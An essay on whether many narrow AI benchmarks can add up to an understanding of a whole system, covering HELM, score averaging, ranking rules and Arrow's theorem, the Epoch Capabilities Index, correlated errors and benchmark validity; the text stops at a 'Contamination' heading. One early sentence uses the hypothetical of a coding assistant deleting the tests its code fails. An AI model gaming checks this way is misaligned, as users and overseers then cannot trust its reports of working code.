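# Can Many Narrow Evaluations Add Up to an Understanding of an AI System?

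## What would it mean to understand a whole AI system?

AI evaluation means running an AI model or system on chosen inputs and judging what it does. Most evaluations are narrow. One tests school mathematics, another tests fixing software bugs, and another tests whether a model will help someone plan a crime. Developers normally release a new large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants) with a table comparing its results on such tests with those of rival models.

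Somebody then has to use that table to make a decision. A hospital wants to know whether the model may draft letters to patients, a regulator whether it needs special safeguards, and a software firm whether to drop the model it already pays for. The table describes parts of the system, but these questions are about the whole system and how it will behave over months of use that no test designer foresaw.

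The problem was less acute for older AI systems. Antoine (2026) points out in *Evaluation and Assessment as Complementary Frameworks* that when engineers built a model for a single task, the evaluation was closely tied to the task, the data and the model. A good score on translation was nearly enough to show that a translation program was good. That tie is looser for general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance everything people will use them for.

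### Benchmarks, capabilities and systems

A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that different models' results are comparable. Benchmarks dominate the field. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, sorted more than 125 papers by goal and method and placed 57% of them in the benchmarking tradition. That figure is rough, because they chose the papers for variety rather than at random. The main purpose of benchmarking is to compare systems. Every system takes the same test, so any difference in score should come from the systems. Burden and colleagues list understanding and assurance as separate purposes. Understanding means finding out what causes a system to behave as it does, and assurance means establishing the conditions under which it is reliable. If a hospital needs assurance, a comparison can show it which of two models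 is better, but it may still not know whether either is good enough.

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. A coding assistant may be able to delete the tests that its own code fails, but whether it tends to do so when a user has asked only for working code is a separate question. One clear success is enough to establish a capability, unless it was luck, while a failure may only mean that the tester asked badly. A single case is little evidence of a propensity, so testers need to measure how often the behaviour occurs and in which situations.

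The model is the trained network, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training. The system is the model together with everything it runs with, including instructions, tools, memory, filters and other models. A model that is bad at managing calendars can be part of a system that is good at it, if the system includes a calendar program and the model calls it. People use systems, and testers have to test systems too, because software called a harness must give the model its tasks and tools and manage its context. The choice of harness can change the score.

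### Four levels of understanding

People who disagree about whether tests can provide an understanding of an AI system often mean different things by "understanding". They may mean summarising past results, predicting new cases, explaining why a result occurs, or knowing what a change to the system would do. One example can illustrate all four. Suppose a firm tries out a coding assistant on 200 tasks and the assistant gets 180 right. It fails 14 of the 24 tasks that involve arithmetic with dates.

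A summary is the least demanding kind of understanding. The firm can report a success rate of 90%, but reporting 42% on dates and 97% on everything else summarizes the same results much better. Either way, the figures describe tasks the assistant has already done.

Prediction means saying how the system will do on tasks it has not yet done. Next week's job involves counting the days from 20 February to 5 March 2028, and nothing in the trial looked quite like that. An engineer who goes back through the 14 failures may notice that the interval runs past the end of a month in every one. She will then expect the system to fail here too, and she can check whether it does.

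She still does not know why. The model may have learned the wrong month lengths. It may know the right lengths but do the arithmetic in text when it should write and run code. Or the model may be fine, and the harness may contain a date tool that treats every month as having 30 days. All three explanations fit the 14 failures, and each would need a different repair.

We would also want to know what a repair would do. If the trouble is that the assistant works out dates directly, an instruction to run code for every date should help. But it might also lead the assistant to run code unnecessarily and run out of time on long jobs it used to finish. Anyone who maintains a system faces this question constantly, since the model, the tools and the instructions all change. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, think the central question of evaluation has shifted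 from how good a model is to whether people can trust a system to behave as intended while things change around it.

The levels are ordered by how demanding they are, but it is sometimes possible to reach one without first reaching those below it. Sailors had usable tide tables long before anyone could explain the tides. The firm could likewise skip the explanation, make the change and rerun the 200 tasks to measure the effect. It would then know only how that change affected those tasks, and would have to run them again for the next change.

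Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, make the gap between predicting and explaining more exact. They treat a model as a function M that takes an input X and some randomness R and produces an output. A behaviour, in their sense, is a simpler function B, which takes the same input and predicts only some feature of the output, for instance whether the text will get stuck in a loop of repetition. The engineer's rule about month ends is a behaviour of this kind. Its value is the mutual information between the rule and the output:

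I(M(X,R); B(X)) = H(M(X,R)) − H(M(X,R) | B(X))

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the output in bits, so the formula gives the number of bits of uncertainty that disappear once the rule's prediction is known. But there is a catch, which Holtzman and colleagues point out themselves. If the model uses no randomness, the most informative rule of all is a complete copy of the model, and a copy leaves everyone exactly as puzzled as before. They therefore add a charge for length and look for the rule that minimises

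|C(B)| + α H(M(X,R) | B(X))

where |C(B)| is the length of the rule in some code and α sets how heavily the leftover uncertainty counts. Short rules that remove a lot of uncertainty win. The result also depends on which inputs one has in mind: a rule that works for the ordinary requests of ordinary users may be worthless for strange ones.

A rule like this describes what a model does but not why. Holtzman and colleagues think that describing what a model does has to guide the search for why, and that benchmarks are a poor source for either. They imagine the "Newformer", a model with a completely new architecture that beats every existing model on the vast majority of benchmarks. Independent laboratories confirm the scores, but nobody can afford to train a second copy, and smaller versions behave differently. From the benchmarks alone, people would know nothing about the Newformer except that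 it is better. A gap between two scores that ought to be close can only hint at where to investigate.

### Newell's twenty questions

Psychologists faced this problem half a century ago. In May 1972 Allen Newell, who worked in both psychology and artificial intelligence, commented on the papers at a symposium at Carnegie-Mellon University. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973), he praised the papers warmly but admitted that he could not see how they would ever add up.

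The title refers to the parlour game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Newell thought experimental psychology was trying to play this game with nature. Researchers found a phenomenon, ran many experiments on it, and then presented the results as evidence for one side of an opposition, such as nature versus nurture or serial versus parallel processing. He listed 59 phenomena and 24 oppositions, and asked his audience to imagine thirty more years of this work, adding about a hundred phenomena and forty oppositions. He doubted that psychology would then have an account of the human mind, because the oppositions never seemed to get settled. For example, a journal he had just received carried a new explanation of why people who hear different items in each ear find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to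 report them in pairs. The original explanation was 18 years old and hundreds of papers had followed it, and Newell was confident that the new one would not settle the question.

Newell saw two causes. People can do the same task by different methods, and an experimenter who does not know which method was used cannot interpret the result. He therefore told his colleagues, "Never average over methods." If each learner goes from ignorance to mastery in a single step, but at different times, the average is a smooth learning curve that describes none of them. The coding assistant's average score could mislead in the same way. Suppose it ran code for 8 of the 24 date tasks and got all 8 right, and worked out the other 16 directly and got 2 right. The 42% in the summary would then combine a 100% success rate with code and a 13% success rate without it, and would change if the assistant used the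 two methods in different proportions.

The other cause was that the experiments were only loosely linked. Each paper used only a qualitative conclusion from earlier papers, such as that there are two memory stores, and dropped the details. A new result could therefore count against one part of the theory without having to fit the rest.

Newell offered three remedies, though he did not claim to know that they would work. One was for psychologists to build complete processing models, programs that actually carry out the experimental task, including the control structure, which decides what step comes next. He thought flow diagrams left too much open. Another was to take one complex task, such as chess, and study all of it. The work he cited that came closest to a finished example was Donald Dansereau's thesis on mental multiplication, with problems like 17 × 638. Dansereau simulated the whole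 process with half a dozen or more parameters, such as the time it takes to move an item in memory. He measured them in separate small experiments instead of tuning them until the simulation matched people's timings. This is perhaps the most useful case in the paper for anyone with many narrow tests, because each small result had a definite place in a model of the whole.

The remaining remedy was to keep the separate small tasks but write one program that could do them all, and perhaps take a standard intelligence test. Newell put much of his later effort into this. According to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he developed a general architecture named SOAR, presented it as a unified theory of cognition, and worked on it until his death in 1992.

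Newell exempted AI from his complaint because each new program did what its predecessors had done and more. A language model does look like one program for many tasks, but Newell wanted a program that was also a theory, with mechanisms that its designers had chosen and could state. A language model's mechanisms came from training and nobody wrote them down, so the model itself needs explaining. Burden and colleagues describe AI research that resembles the work Newell criticised. Each study tests one narrow hypothesis about a model with a few purpose-built tasks, and Burden and colleagues find the results hard to combine into a full account of any system. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, Love and Mok (2023) revive the critique against a proposal to judge models of vision by a checklist of laboratory findings. They object that such a checklist leaves out the most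 basic test, whether the model can do its job.

AI models are easier to study than Newell's human subjects. Holtzman and colleagues note that experiments on a generative model are easy to store and repeat, and that watching the model does not disturb it the way watching a natural system may.

### HELM and the attempt at breadth

To combine evaluation results, we need them for the same models under the same conditions, and in 2022 they mostly did not exist. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that the average model had published results for only 17.9%, or about three, of the 16 uses they then tested with a range of metrics. The original papers for two major models, T5 and one of Anthropic's, had no datasets in common.

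Their project, HELM for short, was the first large attempt to cover language models broadly and uniformly. It starts from a grid. Down one side are scenarios, each a combination of a task, a domain and a language (answering questions about news articles in English, for example). Along the other are seven kinds of metric:

- accuracy
- calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its rate of being right
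- robustness, or how accuracy holds up against disturbances such as typing errors
- fairness, which includes how accuracy holds up when the dialect changes
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of 16 core scenarios with seven metrics, or 87.5%. They added 26 scenarios to test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation, and ran 30 models from 12 organisations. The average share of core scenarios on which a model had been tested rose from 17.9% to 96.0%. The evaluation took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones.

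All 30 models are now obsolete, but their results illustrate how a grid can reveal problems that accuracy scores alone would miss. A Microsoft and NVIDIA model had the third-highest accuracy on a test of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the testers altered the text. On a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned the same way as prejudice in society at large.

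Liang and colleagues wanted to evaluate models rather than systems, but they could not run a model on a task without adaptation, their term for a procedure that turns a model into a system able to handle new cases. They gave every model the same plain prompts with five worked examples, and warned that another procedure might have changed the results. They also treated each model as a black box, with no access to its internal workings or training data. On the ladder of summary, prediction, explanation and change, HELM's results are therefore at summary, though they give a far richer summary than anyone had before.

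Models are harder to rank on a grid of scores than on an ordinary benchmark, which gives each model one number. On a grid, one model is usually ahead in some cells and behind in others, so calling either one better requires deciding how much each cell matters. A firm that wants a model for mobile phones will care more about efficiency than a law office will. Liang and colleagues did not believe that any single way of combining the cells could suit every user and every set of values, and they left aggregation to future work. They did grant that single numbers, though crude, help people make decisions, much as GDP does. Others have since built composite indices, which combine each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

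### The museum objection

A year before HELM, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite benchmark can stand for general ability. Their title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

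Their two main cases are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of English-language tasks. Their complaint is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. GLUE's designers collected 30 proposals from colleagues and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. One would expect the tasks in a test of general language understanding to be derived instead from a theory of what understanding involves. ImageNet's coverage is uneven despite its size. An analysis of its 2011 version traced 45% of the images to the United States and about 1% each to China and India.

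Averaging scores across tasks makes things worse, because the same accuracy can mean different things in different tasks. Raji and colleagues borrow this point from the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be fine for sorting irises, but even 99% is barely acceptable for sorting mushrooms that someone intends to eat. The average of those two scores has no clear meaning.

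Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks but tie them to concrete tasks with a stated scope. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, including audits, close analysis of errors, and ablation, in which researchers remove one component of a system to see what it contributed. Ablation directly tests what a change would do. They argue that expanding a benchmark will not fix it, and compare this to adding more rooms to a museum.

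HELM covers many more scenarios and answers part of the objection. Liang and colleagues mapped out possible uses and metrics before choosing which to include, so anyone can see what is missing, including languages other than English, clinical and financial text, and planning. But they concede the central point that no evaluation can cover every scenario, and their definition of holistic evaluation includes acknowledging that it is incomplete.

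Still, the fact that benchmarks are finite is a weaker objection than the museum story suggests, because every measurement is finite. A pollster can question a thousand people and draw sound conclusions about millions because the population is known and the sample is random. By contrast, nobody can list everything people will ask of a general-purpose system, and benchmark designers choose tasks that seem important and are feasible to run, rather than sampling at random. To infer performance on untested tasks from performance on tested ones, we therefore need other evidence, chiefly that performance on different tasks is correlated closely enough for some to stand in for others. Raji and colleagues studied how people built and used two particular benchmarks and did not test for this correlation, so finding out whether it holds for today's models requires data on their scores.

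## How are many test scores combined?

Few people who rely on AI evaluations study a full grid of scores like HELM's. Most see a single number for each model, or a ranking, and someone had to choose a rule for combining the scores to produce it. The three main rules are to average the scores, to combine the rankings from the separate tests, and to assume that each model has one underlying ability and estimate it from all the scores.

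An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Models A and B take the same four tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

### Averaging the scores

A and B have the same average score, but hardly any users would find them equally useful. If tests 1 and 2 involve writing code and tests 3 and 4 involve reading medical notes, a software firm will want A, and a clinic will want B or neither.

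A plain average gives each test the same weight, which is itself a choice. If tests 1 and 2 count double, A gets (180 + 180 + 30 + 30) / 6 = 70 and beats B, which stays at 60. If tests 3 and 4 count double instead, A drops to 50 and loses. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a proposal to use voting rules in benchmarking, points out that averaging assumes a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another. In a plain average, each point gained on one test offsets a point lost on another.

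A benchmark can also give subjects different weights that nobody chose, because subjects with more questions count for more. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduced BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions, each labeled by subject and the skill it requires. The labels show that more than half the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, are about the humanities and social sciences. The Korean counterpart of MMLU is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that does worse on the Korean exam may therefore be weak at science rather than at Korean.

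BenchHub also tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the 105 possible pairs, 31 (29.5%) swapped order between Science and Art & Sports. Among pairs whose overall accuracy was within five percentage points, the median gap was 1.24 points overall, but 4.70 within subject categories and 5.02 within skill categories. These gaps are far smaller than those between A and B, and some close pairs would swap places by chance. The subject labels also contain errors, because the program that assigned them was right about 87% of the time. Even so, a buyer who cares about one subject could easily pick the wrong model from the totals.

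Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, tried to measure this unevenness with a statistic they call HARMONY. They ran 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they grouped questions on which the model's predicted answers were similar, and calculated its accuracy in each group. They then gave every group a share p, which is larger for big groups and for groups where accuracy is close to the overall mean:

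p_i ∝ w_i exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

Here w_i is the group's fraction of the questions, a_i is the model's accuracy on that group, μ is the overall accuracy, and b sets how fast the group's share shrinks as a_i moves away from μ. HARMONY is the entropy of these shares divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the shares are equal. A high value is supposed to mean that the overall accuracy represents the individual groups well.

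Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions that were too similar to others, so that no group of questions dominated, and scored the models again. Accuracy barely changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. But it changed substantially on PubMedQA, which tests medical knowledge, because the totals there had depended heavily on which kinds of question were common.

HARMONY can detect a few groups that differ from the rest, but it misses an even split between strengths and weaknesses, such as model A's. All of A's scores are exactly 30 points from its mean. If the four tests are treated as equal groups within one benchmark, the four shares are therefore equal and A's HARMONY is a perfect 1, the same as B's. A report with room for four numbers should give all four scores.

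### Combining the rankings

One appealing way to combine test scores is to keep only the order in which each test ranks the models, because nobody then has to decide whether ten points on a hard test are worth ten points on an easy one. This method treats each test as a ballot and uses a voting rule to combine them.

HELM's leaderboard works this way, despite its makers' doubts about any single way of combining scores. It ranks models by mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins, averaged over the scenarios. When the results are complete, this gives the same order as the Borda count, which ranks models by their average place on the ballots.

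Our two models tie again, since each comes first twice and second twice. If we add model C, which scores 70, 70, 20 and 20 and so does worse than A on every test, the order is A, C, B on tests 1 and 2 and B, A, C on tests 3 and 4. A's average place is 1.5 and B's is 2, so A wins. But if C had scored 50, 50, 40 and 40, the orders would have been A, B, C and B, C, A, and B would have won by the same margin. C averages 45 in both cases and nobody would choose it, but its scores determine whether A or B wins, even though A's and B's own scores stay the same.

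This happens with real models too. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that removing a low-ranked model from HELM could change which model came first. They also simulated a thousand other selections of scenarios, each time drawing 16 at random, with repeats allowed, from HELM's 16 core scenarios. They concluded that a different but equally valid selection would quite likely have produced a different winner. The number of questions in each scenario mattered much less, and using a tenth of them gave nearly the same ranks.

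In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated metrics, rather than tasks, as the voters. They ranked models by accuracy, running time and length of answer on each of MMLU's 57 subjects. For high-school world history, they ranked 15 accurate models, then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them. Adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth and GPT-3.5 from fifth to fourth, reversing the order of those two models. They found such swaps in 44 of the 57 subjects.

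One fix is to compare the models two at a time and decide each pair by a majority of ballots. Llama 2 then cannot affect the comparison between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, but the majority results can form a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Such cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer rule can avoid trouble in every case. Suppose there are at least two voters and three candidates, and the rule must produce a consistent overall ranking from any set of ballots. It then cannot meet all of these conditions:

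- If every voter prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
- No single voter always determines the result.
- The order of x and y depends only on how the voters rank x against y.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. They call a benchmark diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and sensitive if changes that should not matter affect the overall result. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package for measuring both properties, gives the examples of adding weak models and changing the metric in irrelevant ways. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive.

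This complicates any attempt to learn about a whole system by adding more kinds of test. If all the tests rank the models in the same order, the overall ranking is stable, but most of the tests are redundant for ranking. A test that disagrees with the others adds new information but makes the overall ranking less stable.

Gordienko and colleagues are more hopeful. Arrow's theorem covers every conceivable set of ballots, and real metrics may produce only some of them. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be placed on a line so that each metric has a single peak and ranks models lower the further they are from it. Voters might rank parties in the same way, by distance from their own position between left and right. In HELM's MMLU data, this pattern held across all 57 subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or about 41%, so it is worth checking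 for the pattern rather than assuming it before trusting a ranking.

### Estimating one underlying ability

Averages and rankings work best when every model has a score on every test. In practice, developers run new models on new tests and drop old tests that are saturated, meaning that most models now get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an attempt to combine these incomplete results into one number per model.

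It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. The idea is that each model has a latent ability, one that no test measures directly, and that each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score to expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability passes that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively.

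| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if able models do badly on it, and a model gets a high ability if it does well on difficult benchmarks. These estimates depend on each other, but they can be determined because different models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks.

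Suppose an old model has taken an easy test and a medium one, a new model has taken the medium test and a hard one, and every slope is 1. The old model gets 50% on the medium test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. The new model gets 88% on the medium test, so its ability is two units higher. It gets 50% on the hard test, so the hard test is two units harder than the medium one. The old model never took the hard test, but the formula predicts that it would score about 12%. The medium test links the two models' results, and it would still link them if every later model scored 100% on it.

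With real data the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs more overlap than this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the original method, included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Its data had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings. The current index requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end of the scale is weak evidence of a model's ability. Epoch AI has also replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible abilities for each model as well as a best estimate.

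If results from many other models show that the four tests are equally difficult and have equal slopes, the method estimates the same ability for A and B, because both average 60, and predicts a score of 60 on every test. This is right for B but wrong by 30 points on every test for A. But suppose the other models' results show that tests 1 and 2 are easier, so that an average of 60 should come from scores of 75, 75, 45 and 45. The predictions are then off by 15 points on every test for both models, so B's scores are as unusual as A's, even though they looked more regular.

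Ho and colleagues found milder cases of this. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot cleanly capture a model's abilities. They used one because hardly anyone had tried to combine benchmarks, and they wanted to see whether the simplest method would work.

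### What ten points mean

The scores determine only differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves every prediction the same. So does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, as with Celsius. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

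Ten points are therefore half the distance between those two models. The formula also predicts that a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds on a benchmark (the expected share of the marks won, divided by the share lost) by e^(10α), which is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. The gain in percentage points depends on where the model starts. Going from 140 to 150 raises a model's expected score on ARC-AGI from 25% to 72%, but going from 170 to 180 raises it only from 99.4% to 99.9%.

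Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130. A model with a higher score is also not necessarily better at everything. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that scores 155 overall but does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model at 160, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field. Small differences may also be noise. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8), which is too close to tell which model is better.

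It is harder to settle whether ten points are the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI thinks that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects that the equal spacing comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI assumed rather than discovered. On that curve, with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the data just as well and would space the models differently. The essay accepts that a different curve would mostly change details, since a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its simple rank.

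The author worries more about which benchmarks get made. People design new tests to distinguish between current models, and many of the tests that appeared from 2024 onwards involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which developers were training models to do at the time. The index shows progress speeding up in 2024, and some of that may come from a change in the tests. The author admits that the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

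I think the objection about spacing is basically right. A ten-point gap is good evidence about which model will do better on benchmarks like those in the index, and roughly by how much. It is much weaker evidence about how much more capable the better model is. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Ten points would then mean tasks four times as long, and steady progress on the index would mean exponential growth in the time horizon.

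### The case for an index

The index's makers defend it mainly as a way to track progress over long periods, which no single benchmark can do. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easier benchmark. A scale that combines easy and hard benchmarks can distinguish the models in each pair. On the original scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

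The other main arguments in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* are that the index can compare models that never took the same test, and that it keeps working as individual benchmarks saturate. New tests extend the top of the scale while old ones hold the bottom in place. The index also takes little extra work, since it reuses existing results. These are good reasons for a historian of AI progress to want it, but they matter less to a hospital choosing between two current models, because the hospital can run both on its own letters.

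Moritz Hardt, co-author of the work on diversity and stability, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026). His book, presented on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that the scientific value of benchmarks lies in how they rank models rather than in the scores. Accuracy figures often fail to carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings carry over surprisingly well. In one experiment, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that was similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

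This fits the instability that Zhang and Hardt found, because a ranking can carry over from one task to another only where the tasks agree. Every design in the ImageNot experiment also had the same training data. Language model developers each choose their own, so a model may lead on a benchmark because its training data suited the test.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* similarly distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to show which direction is better, and as a certificate that a system is good enough. A ranking can serve as a compass, but a hospital that needs assurance wants a certificate.

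## Do the faults of single tests cancel out?

A certificate requires scores that are accurate in themselves, and single benchmarks are often inaccurate. People who combine them hope the errors go in different directions. If one test scores a model a few points too low and another a few points too high, the average should be closer to the truth than most single scores. How well this works depends on how much the errors have in common.

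### When errors average away

Suppose n tests all measure the same ability, and a perfect test would give a model its true score. Each real test misses that score by some error. The errors average zero and have variance s², and any two of them have correlation r, which is high when tests tend to miss in the same direction. To find the variance of the mean score, add up all the variances and covariances of the errors and divide by n². There are n variances of size s² and n(n − 1) covariances of size rs²:

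variance of the mean = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the mean and the true score. Here it is for s = 10 points:

| Number of tests | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

If each test has a standard error of 10 points and the tests' errors are unrelated, averaging forty tests reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging forty tests reduces it only to 5.6 points, about the same as for three independent tests. Another 360 tests would barely help, because the standard error of the average can't fall below s√r, where s is the standard error of one test and r is the correlation between errors. Here that limit is about 5.5 points.

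Each error can be treated as the sum of a common part, which is the same on every test, and a private part, which is specific to that test. With r = 0.3, the common part is typically about 5.5 points and the private part about 8.4. Averaging shrinks the private part but not the common part.

The errors may also not average to zero. If every test scores a system eight points too low, the mean will be eight points too low, however many tests there are. This error can't be detected from the scores alone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats agreement between several tests of mathematical reasoning as part of the evidence that they measure the same thing. That is reasonable, but tests with the same fault will also agree.

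The 10 and the 0.3 are only illustrations. Measuring r directly would require knowing the models' true scores, which the tests are meant to estimate. Researchers can instead look for faults that many benchmarks share.

### What 445 benchmarks have in common

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for weaknesses in the construct validity of benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, the experts answered 21 questions about what its designers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed.

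Nearly every article had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

The features that tests share matter most for averaging. Designers reused data from existing benchmarks in 42.6% of cases, scored at least some answers by exact match in 81.3%, and required structured formats such as JSON in 21.1%. Exact match gives a mark only when the answer is identical to the stored one. A model that reasons well but formats its answers badly will lose marks both on tests scored this way and on those that require structured formats.

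Bean and colleagues give another example, AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers. Adding more calculator-free exams to the collection would not fill this gap.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should:

- define what they want to measure
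- measure only that
- choose a representative sample of tasks
- acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse
- prepare for contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse the models' errors
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should

Bean and colleagues try these out on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems. Its designers said the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues would assess the effect of each. They would also let a model submit an unevaluated expression, so that an arithmetic slip does not count as a reasoning failure. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity where people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning.

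Most of this advice improves one benchmark at a time and so reduces s. The advice on reused data and contamination applies more directly to r. But we cannot learn how large r is from the review, because the experts recorded what articles reported and did not measure how far off any score was. They also agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article, and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

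Reused data can carry wrong answers from one benchmark into the next. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for them in seven benchmarks with about 21,000 questions, using the responses of 114 models. On a sound question, stronger models are more likely to give the official answer. If they are less likely to give it, the official answer is probably wrong. Land and Bikel used a longer version of the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, applied to single questions:

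P(model gives the official answer) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its slope. The new terms are c, the rate at which very weak models give the official answer, and d, the rate for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the question if d = 0 explained the responses better.

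According to several strong models, whose judgements GPT-5.4 combined, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong official answers. This check is not fully independent, because a misconception that strong models share could both trigger a flag and confirm it. But Land and Bikel also read flagged questions themselves, and found errors from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, that later benchmarks had copied unchanged, sometimes in many variants. Averaging a benchmark with others derived from it therefore counts the same wrong answers more than once.

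### Contamination

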